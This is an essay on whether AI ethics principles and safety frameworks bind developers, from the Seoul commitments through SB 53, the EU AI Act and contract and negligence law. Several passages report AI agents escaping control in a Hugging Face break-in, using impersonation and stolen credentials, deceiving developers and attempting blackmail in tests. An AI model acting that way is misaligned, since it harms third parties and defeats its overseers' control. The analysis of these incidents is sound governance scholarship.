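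In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the commitments in the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, a demanding comparison for such a young field. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company could score 54% by adopting its competitors' best practice on every criterion.

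Most of the companies left themselves a choice at the important points, writing that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development or would take it "as appropriate". Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues scored the text of the frameworks, not the companies' conduct, so a firm could be more or less careful than its document suggests.

There is less evidence about what developers do, and it comes mostly from the companies themselves. Anthropic and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that they had put most of their frameworks into practice, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind said implementation was still in progress. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) found that 75% of the changes between successive versions of published frameworks weakened or removed a commitment. The Seoul commitments probably produced some new documents, but it is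 much less certain that they made companies more careful.

### What medicine has and AI development lacks

Many AI principles resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, justice, avoiding harm and doing good. Doctors appear to be guided by theirs, which gave people some hope that AI principles would guide developers too. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argued that the comparison fails because AI development lacks four things that medicine has.

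Doctors and patients share the aim of making the patient healthy, and doctors have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. A developer of software that sets insurance premiums has no equivalent of a patient. The insurer wants profitable customers, the customers want low premiums, and the developer's employer owes its main duty to shareholders.

Hospitals also have budgets, and drug companies seek profits. Mittelstadt answers that strict regulation prevents them from putting either ahead of patients. This is true, but it suggests that regulation explains much of what he attributes to the common aim. Civil engineers, for example, build bridges that mostly stay up, even though their clients want them to be cheap.

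Medicine also has a long professional history in which failures led to more detailed rules. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, was paternalistic, and respect for patients' choices came later. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI ethics is only about ten years old, and failures may lead to better rules there too. But AI developers may never agree on good practice to the extent that doctors largely do, because they come from many disciplines and build systems for almost every purpose.

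The third thing is proven methods for putting principles into practice. Doctors rarely have to reason from first principles when treating patients, because ethics committees, licensing boards and hospitals have already turned the principles into rules, policies and precedents. AI developers had nothing comparable in 2019. IEEE 7000 and 7001 have since given them published methods for handling ethical concerns and transparency, but calling these methods proven would require evidence that they lead to better products.

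Finally, a doctor can lose the right to practise for serious misconduct. Most programmers have no licence to lose, and Corrêa and colleagues point out that neither IEEE nor the ACM can stop anyone from writing software. There is no good reply to this objection, because a voluntary set of principles can include accountability but gives nobody the power to revoke a licence.

Mittelstadt granted that principles can focus public debate and that in medicine they provide a common language. A nurse who thinks a surgeon is ignoring a patient's wishes can call it a question of autonomy, and the surgeon will know what she means. An engineer can likewise raise "transparency" with a company lawyer. But Mittelstadt warned that agreement on words such as "fairness" can hide disagreement about what they require. The engineer may want a log of every decision while the lawyer is thinking of a paragraph on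 the website, and they still have to settle what the company will do.

### Are the principles useless without enforcement?

In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) compared 21 guidelines, including the Asilomar Principles and two versions of Ethically Aligned Design (EAD), and asked whether guidelines affect decisions in AI. His short answer was "No, most often not." A company that breaks its principles risks bad publicity, and a professional body may restrict the membership of someone who does, but he considered both threats weak.

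He approached the question from theory and noted that almost nobody had studied how companies implement ethical goals, so "most often" is a judgement, not a measurement. He also noted that the topics guidelines mention most frequently, such as privacy and fairness, have technical fixes, and that companies had already released tools for detecting bias. This might be a sign that the guidelines influenced companies, but it might also mean that drafters preferred problems engineers already knew how to solve.

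This criticism has become more relevant as companies write their own commitments. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes how AI companies define safety, judge whether they have met their own definition and interpret the results, without having to justify their decisions before any forum. When an outside body writes the principles, companies no longer set the definition themselves, but they still judge their own compliance.

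Outsiders can apply some pressure even without a forum. Stelling and colleagues cite research showing that companies often respond to public ratings when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. In the Future of Life Institute's index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between winter 2025 and summer 2026, and the institute credits Meta with publishing a more detailed framework. It isn't clear that Meta published it because of the rating. Over the same period xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and for the first time since the first edition it didn't return the institute's survey. Bad publicity probably influences companies most when they already care what safety researchers think of them.

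Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, went further than Hagendorff and concluded that the principles are useless. He called them meaningless, because people dispute the terms and have trouble applying them; isolated, because the industry and its education system largely ignore ethics; and toothless, because breaking them has no consequences.

Defenders of guidelines accept that some of Munn's criticism applies to some guidelines, but they reject his conclusion. They argue that guidelines are still immature, that their faults may be fixable, and that some guidelines already include the alternatives Munn proposes. His first complaint, that principles are vague, does seem fixable, for example by replacing "transparency" with a requirement for a log with dates and times. Universities could also teach more ethics, although the ACM experiment gives little reason to expect that having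 students read a code would do much.

The defence is less convincing on consequences. Drafters can clarify vague wording, but they can't fine a company for ignoring a guideline, so enforcement has to come from an employer, a customer or a legislature. Still, calling the principles "useless" is an overstatement, because a principle that has no effect on the first developer who reads it may still give a standards committee something to work from.

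### Ethics washing

A harsher charge is that principles do harm by enabling ethics washing, which means publishing ethical principles in order to look responsible and avoid regulation. AI Myths traces the term to a backlash in 2019, when guidelines had become popular among policymakers as a way to govern AI without holding back innovation. A post on Uppsala University's Ethics Blog explains that an ethical framework should ideally set boundaries for development. The worry is that companies instead use it to persuade legislators that legal limits are unnecessary.

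Hagendorff made this argument about industry guidelines in general, and Mittelstadt found it difficult to dismiss. The argument combines a claim about motives with a claim about results, and the evidence for each is different.

The Future of Life Institute reported in 2026 that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring public statements that didn't match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. The institute is hardly neutral, since it published the Asilomar Principles and campaigns on AI policy, but independent experts gave its grades. A company that opposes a law requiring what its own principles promise invites suspicion about its motives. But it may have an honest objection to the details of the bill, so each case needs examining separately.

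The claim about results looks weaker. If the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines were meant to prevent a law, they failed, because the AI Act followed five years later. In the United States, the companies intended the White House commitments to last until regulations covering the same issues came into force. President Biden's executive order on AI included some mandatory requirements, but his successor rescinded it, while the voluntary commitments stayed in place. The reversal was the result of an election, and there is little reason to blame the commitments for it.

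Principles that a company publishes cynically can still cause it trouble. Wang and colleagues could give Apple a score of 13% only because it had signed commitments specific enough to assess, and their study would not have included a company that had promised nothing.

### What later standards and laws take from principles

The best evidence that principle sets have an effect is their influence on later texts. Ethically Aligned Design (EAD) is directly connected to the standards IEEE 7000 and IEEE 7001 because all three came out of the same initiative.

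*The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) collected 100 sets of principles from 29 countries and looked for attempts to implement them. It found 121 attempts, from only 14 countries. These included 28 pieces of software, 20 laws and regulations, 16 tools for assessing algorithms and 8 standards. But another 26, more than a fifth of the total, were themselves guidelines. The count also can't show that the principles caused the laws, since legislators may have been responding to the same problems as the people who drafted the principles.

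Safety frameworks provide a better test of cause and effect. In these documents, a company sets danger thresholds for its own models and explains what it will do when a model reaches one. Legislators might well have thought of transparency without a principle set, but they are much less likely to have invented safety frameworks independently. Companies began to publish the frameworks voluntarily in September 2023, and at the Seoul summit in May 2024 more companies promised governments that they would do the same. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a California law have since included such frameworks in their requirements. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) says the EU code built on the summit commitments.

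Mittelstadt had written that the principled approach could count as a success if AI ethics led to a regulatory framework with clear fiduciary duties towards users and the people whose data a system processes. The AI Act gives providers many duties but doesn't require them to put users' interests first, as a doctor must with a patient, so by his standard the success is only partial.

Companies also gain from this route, because by writing the first version of a document they influence what legislators later think is reasonable to require. The median framework scored 18%. If a law requires a framework but sets no criteria for its contents, a company can comply with a weak one. The EU code does set criteria, which were easier to write once regulators could see what the companies had left out.

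## When does a non-binding principle gain legal force?

Safety frameworks went from voluntary documents to a legal requirement in about two years, but most AI principles never become legally binding. In *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023), Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues classified 200 sets of guidelines, counting 98% as soft law and 4.5%, or nine documents, as containing stricter rules. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so at least five documents must be in both categories, presumably because they mix legal rules with advice. If only the nine documents had any binding content, 95.5% had none.

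That correction is small. The same review also found that about 20% of the documents, some 40, proposed regulation by the state. Only nine documents had any binding content, so most of those calling for legal rules had no legal force themselves.

The count also describes each document as it stood at the time. A text with no force can acquire some later if a regulator, a customer, a judge or a legislature does something with it. There are six main ways this happens:

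| What happens to the wording | Legal basis | Example | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company makes a public promise and breaks it | Consumer protection law | The Everalbum settlement (2021) | Regulators, state attorneys general, sometimes customers |
| A statute makes a company keep to its own published framework | The statute | California's SB 53 | The attorney general |
| A buyer or certifier puts it in an agreement | Contract law | US federal contracts for language models | The other party |
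| A court uses it to judge whether someone took reasonable care | Negligence | *Montgomery v Lanarkshire* (2015) | The injured person |
| A legislature copies it, or relies on a technical standard | The statute | The EU AI Act | Regulators |
| Governments put it in a treaty | International law | The Council of Europe convention | Mostly other governments |

### Broken promises

American federal law prohibits deceptive business practices. Under a 1983 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably about something likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead. Companies don't have to publish principles, but a company that tells customers how it behaves is making a representation, which can break this law if it is false.

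Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, told users that it would delete their pictures if they deactivated their accounts. According to the FTC, it kept them. The 2021 settlement required the company to delete those pictures and the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos, a loss that can hurt an AI company more than a fine.

The case was easy to bring because the promise about photos could easily be checked. A statement like "We are committed to responsible AI" is legally much safer for the company. American lawyers call such a statement puffery, a boast too vague for a reasonable customer to rely on. Most headline principles are closer to puffery than to the promise about photos, since they describe what ought to happen rather than what the company does.

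A company takes a bigger risk by claiming to comply with a principle set than by signing it. A statement such as "our models meet all 23 Asilomar Principles" is a claim of fact. For a highly autonomous agent, it implies that the company can assure the agent's alignment, which no leading developer can yet do.

State laws also prohibit deception, often with penalties for each violation. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The suit has ten claims, including deceptive practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). According to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the company marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings.

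Plaintiffs can also use a company's candid statements about risk against it in court. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four non-profits sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and rely heavily on what the companies' leaders have said about the dangers of AI. For example, they quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%. They argue that the companies know they can't reliably control their systems and build them anyway. Unlike a state, private plaintiffs under this Californian law must show that they lost money or property through the practice they complain about, which is hard to show for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

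### SB 53: a company's own framework as law

A company can avoid most of this by promising nothing. California closed that exit for the largest developers with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers models that take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must:

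- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year
- publish any material change within 30 days, with the reasons for it
- publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury
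- make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how well they follow their framework

The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets its danger thresholds, protects its model weights and uses outside assessors, but the act lets the company choose the thresholds.

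It is unusual for a law to hold each company to its own promises. A company whose framework promises a particular test before every release breaks the law if it skips the test, even if nobody comes to harm, while a competitor that never promised the test can lawfully skip it. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, each penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

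*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends the approach as a way to gather evidence. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own safeguards, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also supports mandatory transparency as a starting point, because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

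Both arguments are reasonable, but holding companies to their own frameworks encourages them to draft cautiously as well as test cautiously. Their voluntary frameworks were already full of phrases like "may consider", and breaking a commitment that says "will" can now cost them $1 million. SB 53 requires companies to explain changes publicly but doesn't stop them from weakening the text.

In August 2025, before the act passed, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat developers as compliant with state law if they voluntarily signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's code of practice, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The legislature adopted only a small part of this proposal, letting the emergency office accept equivalent federal incident-reporting rules.

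The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks, when a watchdog, The Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI told Nolan (2026), a reporter at Fortune, that it was "confident in our compliance". The company maintained that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods, and that its framework was ambiguous on this point. The attorney general's department would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty under the act seems to have followed.

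Under SB 53, a judge may have to decide what OpenAI meant by the ambiguous sentence. A year earlier, this would have been only an argument between the company and its critics. It would be odd if the sentence's ambiguity became OpenAI's best defence, since OpenAI wrote it.

The act did less well with the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack did not meet the threshold for reporting. Under the act's definition of a critical safety incident, loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. A model deceiving its developer can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Scott Wiener, who wrote the act, blames Governor Gavin Newsom for vetoing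 his broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's SB 53, but developers have 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident, and fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has passed a similar law.

The courts could still limit such laws. In a case now before a federal appeals court, xAI is challenging a different Californian act, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the brief the institute filed in support of greater transparency. Companies in such cases argue that forced disclosure violates their freedom of speech and gives away trade secrets. If that argument succeeds for training data, companies will almost certainly use it to challenge rules requiring them to disclose their safety frameworks.

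### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws: the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance, which protects rights that a community shares. That page does not cite SB 53, and *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary of the complaint on the forum LessWrong, lists no claim under SB 53 either.

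The claims depend on OpenAI's own statements to very different degrees:

| Claim | What the state has to show | Does it need OpenAI's promises? |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent practice | The public was likely to be deceived about OpenAI's safeguards | Yes, for this part of the claim |
| Unfair practice | OpenAI developed powerful models without safeguards to match the risk | No |
| Public nuisance | OpenAI's practices interfered with rights that many people share | No |

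In its first claim, the state alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. Bonta says the company had missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping in the weeks before the attack, and learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

The suit relies on what OpenAI published, but in its opening account of the deception the state cites descriptions of safeguards, not a charter or a list of principles. "We test our models in secure environments" is either true or false at a given time, while "AI systems should be secure" would have given Bonta almost no basis for a deception claim, because the attack doesn't make it false.

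The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". That failure would be deceptive if OpenAI had told people it followed the policies, but not on its own, because the public can't be misled by a policy it has never seen. Without such a statement, the failure is mainly evidence for the unfairness claim, since it suggests that the company knew which precautions were sensible and didn't take them.

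Another allegation concerns incidents that OpenAI did not disclose. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had disclosed only 27 publicly. Whether that misled anyone probably depends on whether OpenAI implied that its public list was complete.

The second part of the fraud claim does not depend on promises. Vinyas notes that it covers the agents' own deception, such as impersonation and the use of stolen credentials. The state treats deception by the software as deception by the company. In its complaint, it refers to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and rejects the idea that the systems went "rogue". This makes a legal claim out of the British roboticists' second rule, that humans are the responsible agents. If a court accepts the claim, the rule will have more legal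 force in California than it ever had in Britain.

OpenAI disputes the suit. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said California was singling out one company for a challenge that every major laboratory had identified, and he pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Those reports are a fair answer to the charge of secrecy, but they came after the statements that the state calls misleading.

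The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, so the total depends on what counts as a violation. If it is each of the 80 incidents, OpenAI would owe $400,000, a trivial sum for the company. If it is each of, say, 100,000 customers who read a misleading statement, the total would be $500 million. California courts have accepted high violation counts before. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

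Bonta also wants OpenAI to surrender profits, and a court order requiring it to stop the unlawful practices and end the nuisance. Vinyas calls these requests "somewhat underspecified", and other states have made more specific ones, such as compulsory disclosure of incidents. If the state wins, a judge will have to turn "adequate safeguards" into instructions OpenAI can follow, and OpenAI would be in contempt of court if it disobeyed them. The case is at an early stage and the allegations are unproven.

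### Contracts and certificates

The simplest way to make a principle binding is to put it in a contract. The parties can copy the text into the contract or just refer to it there (incorporation by reference). The obligation comes from the agreement, so the principle binds the parties even if it was written as guidance.

The US government has used contracts to give its own AI principles legal force. A July 2025 executive order set two "Unbiased AI Principles" for language models that federal agencies buy. The first is that models "shall be truthful" when users ask for facts or analysis, and the second is that they shall be neutral, non-partisan tools. Both are worded as duties of the model, but agencies must, as far as practicable, write compliance into their contracts, which makes the supplier responsible. A supplier that doesn't comply and fails to fix the problem can lose the contract and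 have to pay for removing its model.

That is a serious consequence for breaking a vague rule. Political neutrality is about as hard to define as fairness, and the customer is the first to judge whether the model meets it. A supplier that disagrees can dispute the judgement afterwards, but many will presumably adjust the model instead.

A certificate is easier for a buyer to check. IEEE's CertifAIEd programme, which grew out of the same initiative as EAD, assesses products against criteria for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. Successful applicants may display IEEE's mark. The city government of Vienna was an early adopter. Value alignment isn't one of the four areas assessed, so a certificate isn't direct evidence of it.

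Applying for the mark is voluntary, but using it has legal consequences. IEEE owns the mark and can withdraw permission to use it. A company that displays it without permission infringes a trademark and probably deceives its customers. If a hospital's tender requires certification, a supplier that loses its certificate during the contract is in breach.

Contracts leave a large gap because normally only the parties can enforce them. A patient harmed by a certified system, for example, can't sue on the hospital's agreement with the supplier. Hugging Face had no agreement with OpenAI about how OpenAI tested its agents, so even a very good contract between OpenAI and its customers wouldn't have helped Hugging Face.

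### Reasonable care

People without a contract can sue for negligence. They have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable person would have done, and caused them harm. No statute lists what a reasonable engineer does, so courts look at how the profession behaves and what it advises its members to do.

In the British case *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), professional guidance helped to change the law even though it was not a statute. Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes, was not told of a 9 to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. They did get stuck, and her son was born with severe disabilities. Under the older case law, the doctor could defend herself by showing that a responsible body of doctors would also have kept quiet. The Supreme Court rejected that test for advice about risks and held that doctors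 must tell patients about any material risk. The judges drew on guidance from the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors.

EAD and the Asilomar Principles are much weaker candidates for legal force. The council can strike a doctor off its register and IEEE has no such power, so a judge has less reason to treat IEEE's advice as the view of a profession. A defendant would also cite EAD's notice that it doesn't necessarily express IEEE's position. No court appears to have decided a negligence case on either text. A claimant would do better with IEEE 7001, because an expert witness can testify that a robot kept no log and that an approved standard for transparency called for one.

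Common practice isn't a complete defence either. In the American case of the *T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather warnings. Hardly any tugs carried radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand found the owners liable anyway, since a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI company could likewise be found negligent even if every laboratory has the same problem, which is particularly relevant in Florida, where negligence is one of the claims against OpenAI.

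A company's own rules can also count against it in court. Many American courts let a jury hear that a defendant broke its internal safety policy, as evidence of what the defendant thought prudent, though usually not as proof of negligence. The drawback is that a company with strict rules gives its opponents more evidence to use against it than a company with no rules does.

### From guidelines to the EU AI Act

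The EU's expert group wrote in 2019 that AI systems "should not represent themselves as humans to users". Article 50 of the AI Act turns this into a legal duty. Providers must design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Unlike the 2019 principle, the article names providers, makes an exception that an outsider can test, and carries a fine.

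The legislators put all seven of the experts' general principles, including transparency and accountability, in recital 27, which describes them as non-binding. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. They create no duties, but judges use them to interpret the articles that do. Parts of the principles' content also appear in the articles, where they are binding.

The duties start at different times. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed the ones for high-risk systems, which had been due in August 2026 and August 2027:

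| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, including social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other provisions, including Article 50, and the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as lifts |

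The requirements for high-risk systems are fairly general. Article 13, for instance, requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, which is not much more precise than a good principle. The detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Under Article 40, a system that meets such a standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*.

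A company may ignore the standards, but then it has to persuade the authorities that its own method is good enough. Most companies will prefer the presumption of compliance that comes with following the standards, so in practice a voluntary document determines what the law requires. The EU's Court of Justice recognised this in *James Elliott Construction* (2016), holding that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private body writes it and nobody has to follow it.

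CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies responsible for the AI standards, missed their April 2025 deadline. They released their first draft for public comment, on quality management, in October 2025, and hoped at the time to complete the main set by the end of 2026. The delay was one of the Commission's main reasons for wanting more time for high-risk systems. Developers would otherwise have had to comply with general wording without the documents meant to explain it.

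IEEE's standards give no such presumption, because only standards from CEN, CENELEC and the telecommunications body ETSI can be harmonised. Even if a robot reached level 4 for every audience under IEEE 7001, its maker would still have to prove separately that it satisfied Article 13. The European bodies could adopt an IEEE text as their own, as ISO and IEC have already done with IEEE 7000, but until then, the standards that came directly out of EAD have no special status under the AI Act.

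### A treaty between governments

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the first to sign. A signature alone doesn't bind a government to carry out the treaty. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states, and then binds only those that have ratified it.

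Its third chapter resembles a principle set, with articles on dignity, transparency, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation, but none on value alignment. The difference is in the wording. Under Article 9, each party "shall adopt or maintain measures to ensure accountability and responsibility" for harm that AI does to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Unlike EAD's accountability headline, this article clearly places the duty on the government.

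A developer therefore has no obligations under the convention until a parliament passes a law or a regulator acts. Governments must apply the principles to public authorities and to companies working on their behalf, but for other companies they can either apply the same obligations or take "other appropriate measures". They can also exempt activities that protect national security. The convention has no court of its own. The parties report to a conference of their own representatives, which can question them but can't impose fines.

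The treaty is therefore binding but undemanding. It is most likely to matter in countries with no AI law, where a government that has ratified it will need measures to report to the conference. In the EU, the AI Act already covers most of the same issues in more detail.

### An endorsement that creates no duty

Official support for a principle can have no legal effect. In 2018 California's legislature adopted ACR 215, a resolution supporting the 23 Asilomar Principles as guiding values for AI development and public policy. ACR 96, a resolution proposed in 2023, had the same purpose.

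These are concurrent resolutions, which express the opinion of the two houses. They don't go to the governor for signature, don't become statutes, and don't require anyone to do anything, so developers were as free to ignore the 23 principles as before.

California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar principles, including assured alignment with human values, in a 2018 resolution. The state's attorney general can't enforce the resolution against OpenAI. A lawyer might quote it to show what the state regards as good policy, but a court would have no reason to treat it as a rule. When the legislature wanted to bind developers in 2025, it left the Asilomar principles out of SB 53 and required the largest companies to keep the promises in their own frameworks.

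## Would more precise wording bind developers better?

California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar Principles without binding anyone to them. It could hardly have made principle 10 binding, because no court could tell whether a developer had assured an agent's alignment with "human values". An obvious remedy is to reword such principles so that an outsider can check whether a developer has complied. Legal scholars have analysed the drawbacks of such precision, and Google and Anthropic have both made fairly precise promises and then withdrawn them.

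### Rules and standards

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, sorts legal commands by when somebody decides what they require. With a rule, lawmakers decide in advance. With a standard, a judge or regulator decides after somebody has acted. "Report a break-in within 72 hours" is a rule, and "report a break-in promptly" is a standard. (A technical standard such as IEEE 7001 consists mostly of rules, so the two uses of the word are almost opposites.)

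Rules cost more to write, because lawmakers have to find the right answer before they know which cases will come up. Standards cost more to use, because companies have to guess what a court will decide, and the court has to decide each case. A rule is therefore more worth its cost when similar cases come up often. If a regulator would spend £500,000 working out the best reporting deadline, and requiring reports "promptly" would instead add £20,000 of legal advice and argument to every incident, the deadline would pay for itself after 25 incidents, but "promptly" would be cheaper for something that happens once a decade.

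Rules also cover some harmless conduct and miss some harmful conduct. SB 53's definition of a critical incident did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face. A duty to report "serious" incidents probably would have, though OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed at length whether the break-in was "serious".

*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) distinguishes how finely a command divides up behaviour from when lawmakers or courts supply that detail. "AI agents may not send email" is a rule because its content is set in advance, but it is a very crude one because it treats all email alike.

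A standard works only if someone other than the person it binds later decides what it requires. Asilomar's principle 10 looks like a standard, but it has no judge or regulator to interpret it, so in practice each developer decides for itself what the principle means.

### Principle 10 as a testable duty

Here is one way to turn principle 10 into a rule. The numbers are invented.

> A company that sells an AI agent able to work for eight hours without human review shall submit it to the national AI institute before release and every six months afterwards. The institute shall run the agent 3,000 times on tasks the company has not seen. If the agent deletes, publishes or takes data without authorisation in any run, the company shall keep it off the market, or withdraw it within seven days, until it passes a new test. A company that misses a deadline shall pay 1% of its annual revenue for each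 week of delay.

| Part | What the rewriting adds | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty-bearer | The company that sells the agent | It can't pass the blame to users | Support from companies, and any cover for agents that a company only uses itself |
| Trigger | Eight hours of work without review | Clear scope | Companies can add a token human check after seven hours |
| Measure | Misuse of data | An outsider can count it | Most human values |
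| Threshold | No misuse in 3,000 runs | A pass or a fail | Support from anyone who wanted 300 runs, or 30,000 |
| Assessor | A public institute with unseen tasks | Companies can't mark their own work | Support from people who distrust governments |
| Deadline | Before release, then every six months | Recent evidence | Durability, if companies start updating agents every week |
| Consequence | Withdrawal and a fine | A reason to comply | Most of the remaining companies, and the option of doing this without a statute |

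The threshold comes from a simple calculation. An agent that misuses data in one of every 1,000 runs on average has about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of completing 3,000 runs without misusing any. A clean result is therefore fairly good evidence that the true rate is below one in 1,000, provided the tests resemble real work.

An agent that misused somebody's data once in 1,000 jobs would still do so 1,000 times a day if it did a million jobs a day. To show a rate below one in a million, the institute would need about three million clean runs. The test would also reject some good agents. One that misuses data once in 10,000 runs, a tenth of the target rate, has a 26% chance of failing. A company could also keep resubmitting a bad agent. With a 5% chance each time, it would more likely than not pass within 14 attempts, so the rule also needs to limit retries.

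The more precise wording loses the most in what it measures. "Human values" now covers only the handling of data, so an agent that talked pensioners into expensive loans would pass. The drafters could add a clause about loans and then another about flattery, but each would need its own test. The wording also drops "goals", because nobody has a reliable way to measure them.

Unseen tasks make the test harder to game, but developers can still train on similar ones, and that training could improve behavior elsewhere as little as it did in Anthropic's blackmail tests. The institute also has to think of the right tasks. Anthropic built the exercise that exposed Claude Mythos 5 only after the model had broken into real systems, and a public institute might not have thought of it any sooner.

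This wording might not have won the 90% support that Asilomar required. If each of the seven additions independently put off only 5% of voters, about 70% would be left, and the fine seems likely to put off more than 5%.

### Google's deleted exclusions

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. It listed seven general aims and four kinds of AI it would not pursue. On 4 February 2025 it replaced the whole text with three broad headings: bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration.

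| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | None "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" | No exclusion |
| Surveillance | None "violating internationally accepted norms" | No exclusion |
| Law and rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" | "Appropriate human oversight" and other measures to align with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" |

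The same nine words appear on both sides of the last row. In 2018 Google used them to limit what it would build. In 2025 it listed them alongside "user goals" and "social responsibility" as things its oversight should align with. The 2018 text would have ruled out a contract for a targeting system, but the 2025 text allows one with appropriate oversight.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change in a blog post. They cited global competition for leadership in AI, and said that democracies should lead its development and that like-minded companies and governments should build AI that "supports national security". Human Rights Watch replied that the decision showed why voluntary principles are no substitute for law. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, told Bloomberg that the company would probably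 now work on technology that can kill people.

The old list ruled some work out for more than six years, although its wording left gaps. "Principal purpose" left room for selling ordinary cloud computing to an army, and Google said in 2018 that it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity. It also warned that the list might "evolve".

Its precision also made the retreat easy to see, because reporters could point to the missing lines. If Google had promised only to "Be socially beneficial", another of the 2018 principles, it could have taken on weapons work without changing the text.

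### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic made a more elaborate pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023. The policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the protections required at each. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes these protections as the ones needed to keep risk acceptable, backed by a commitment to pause.

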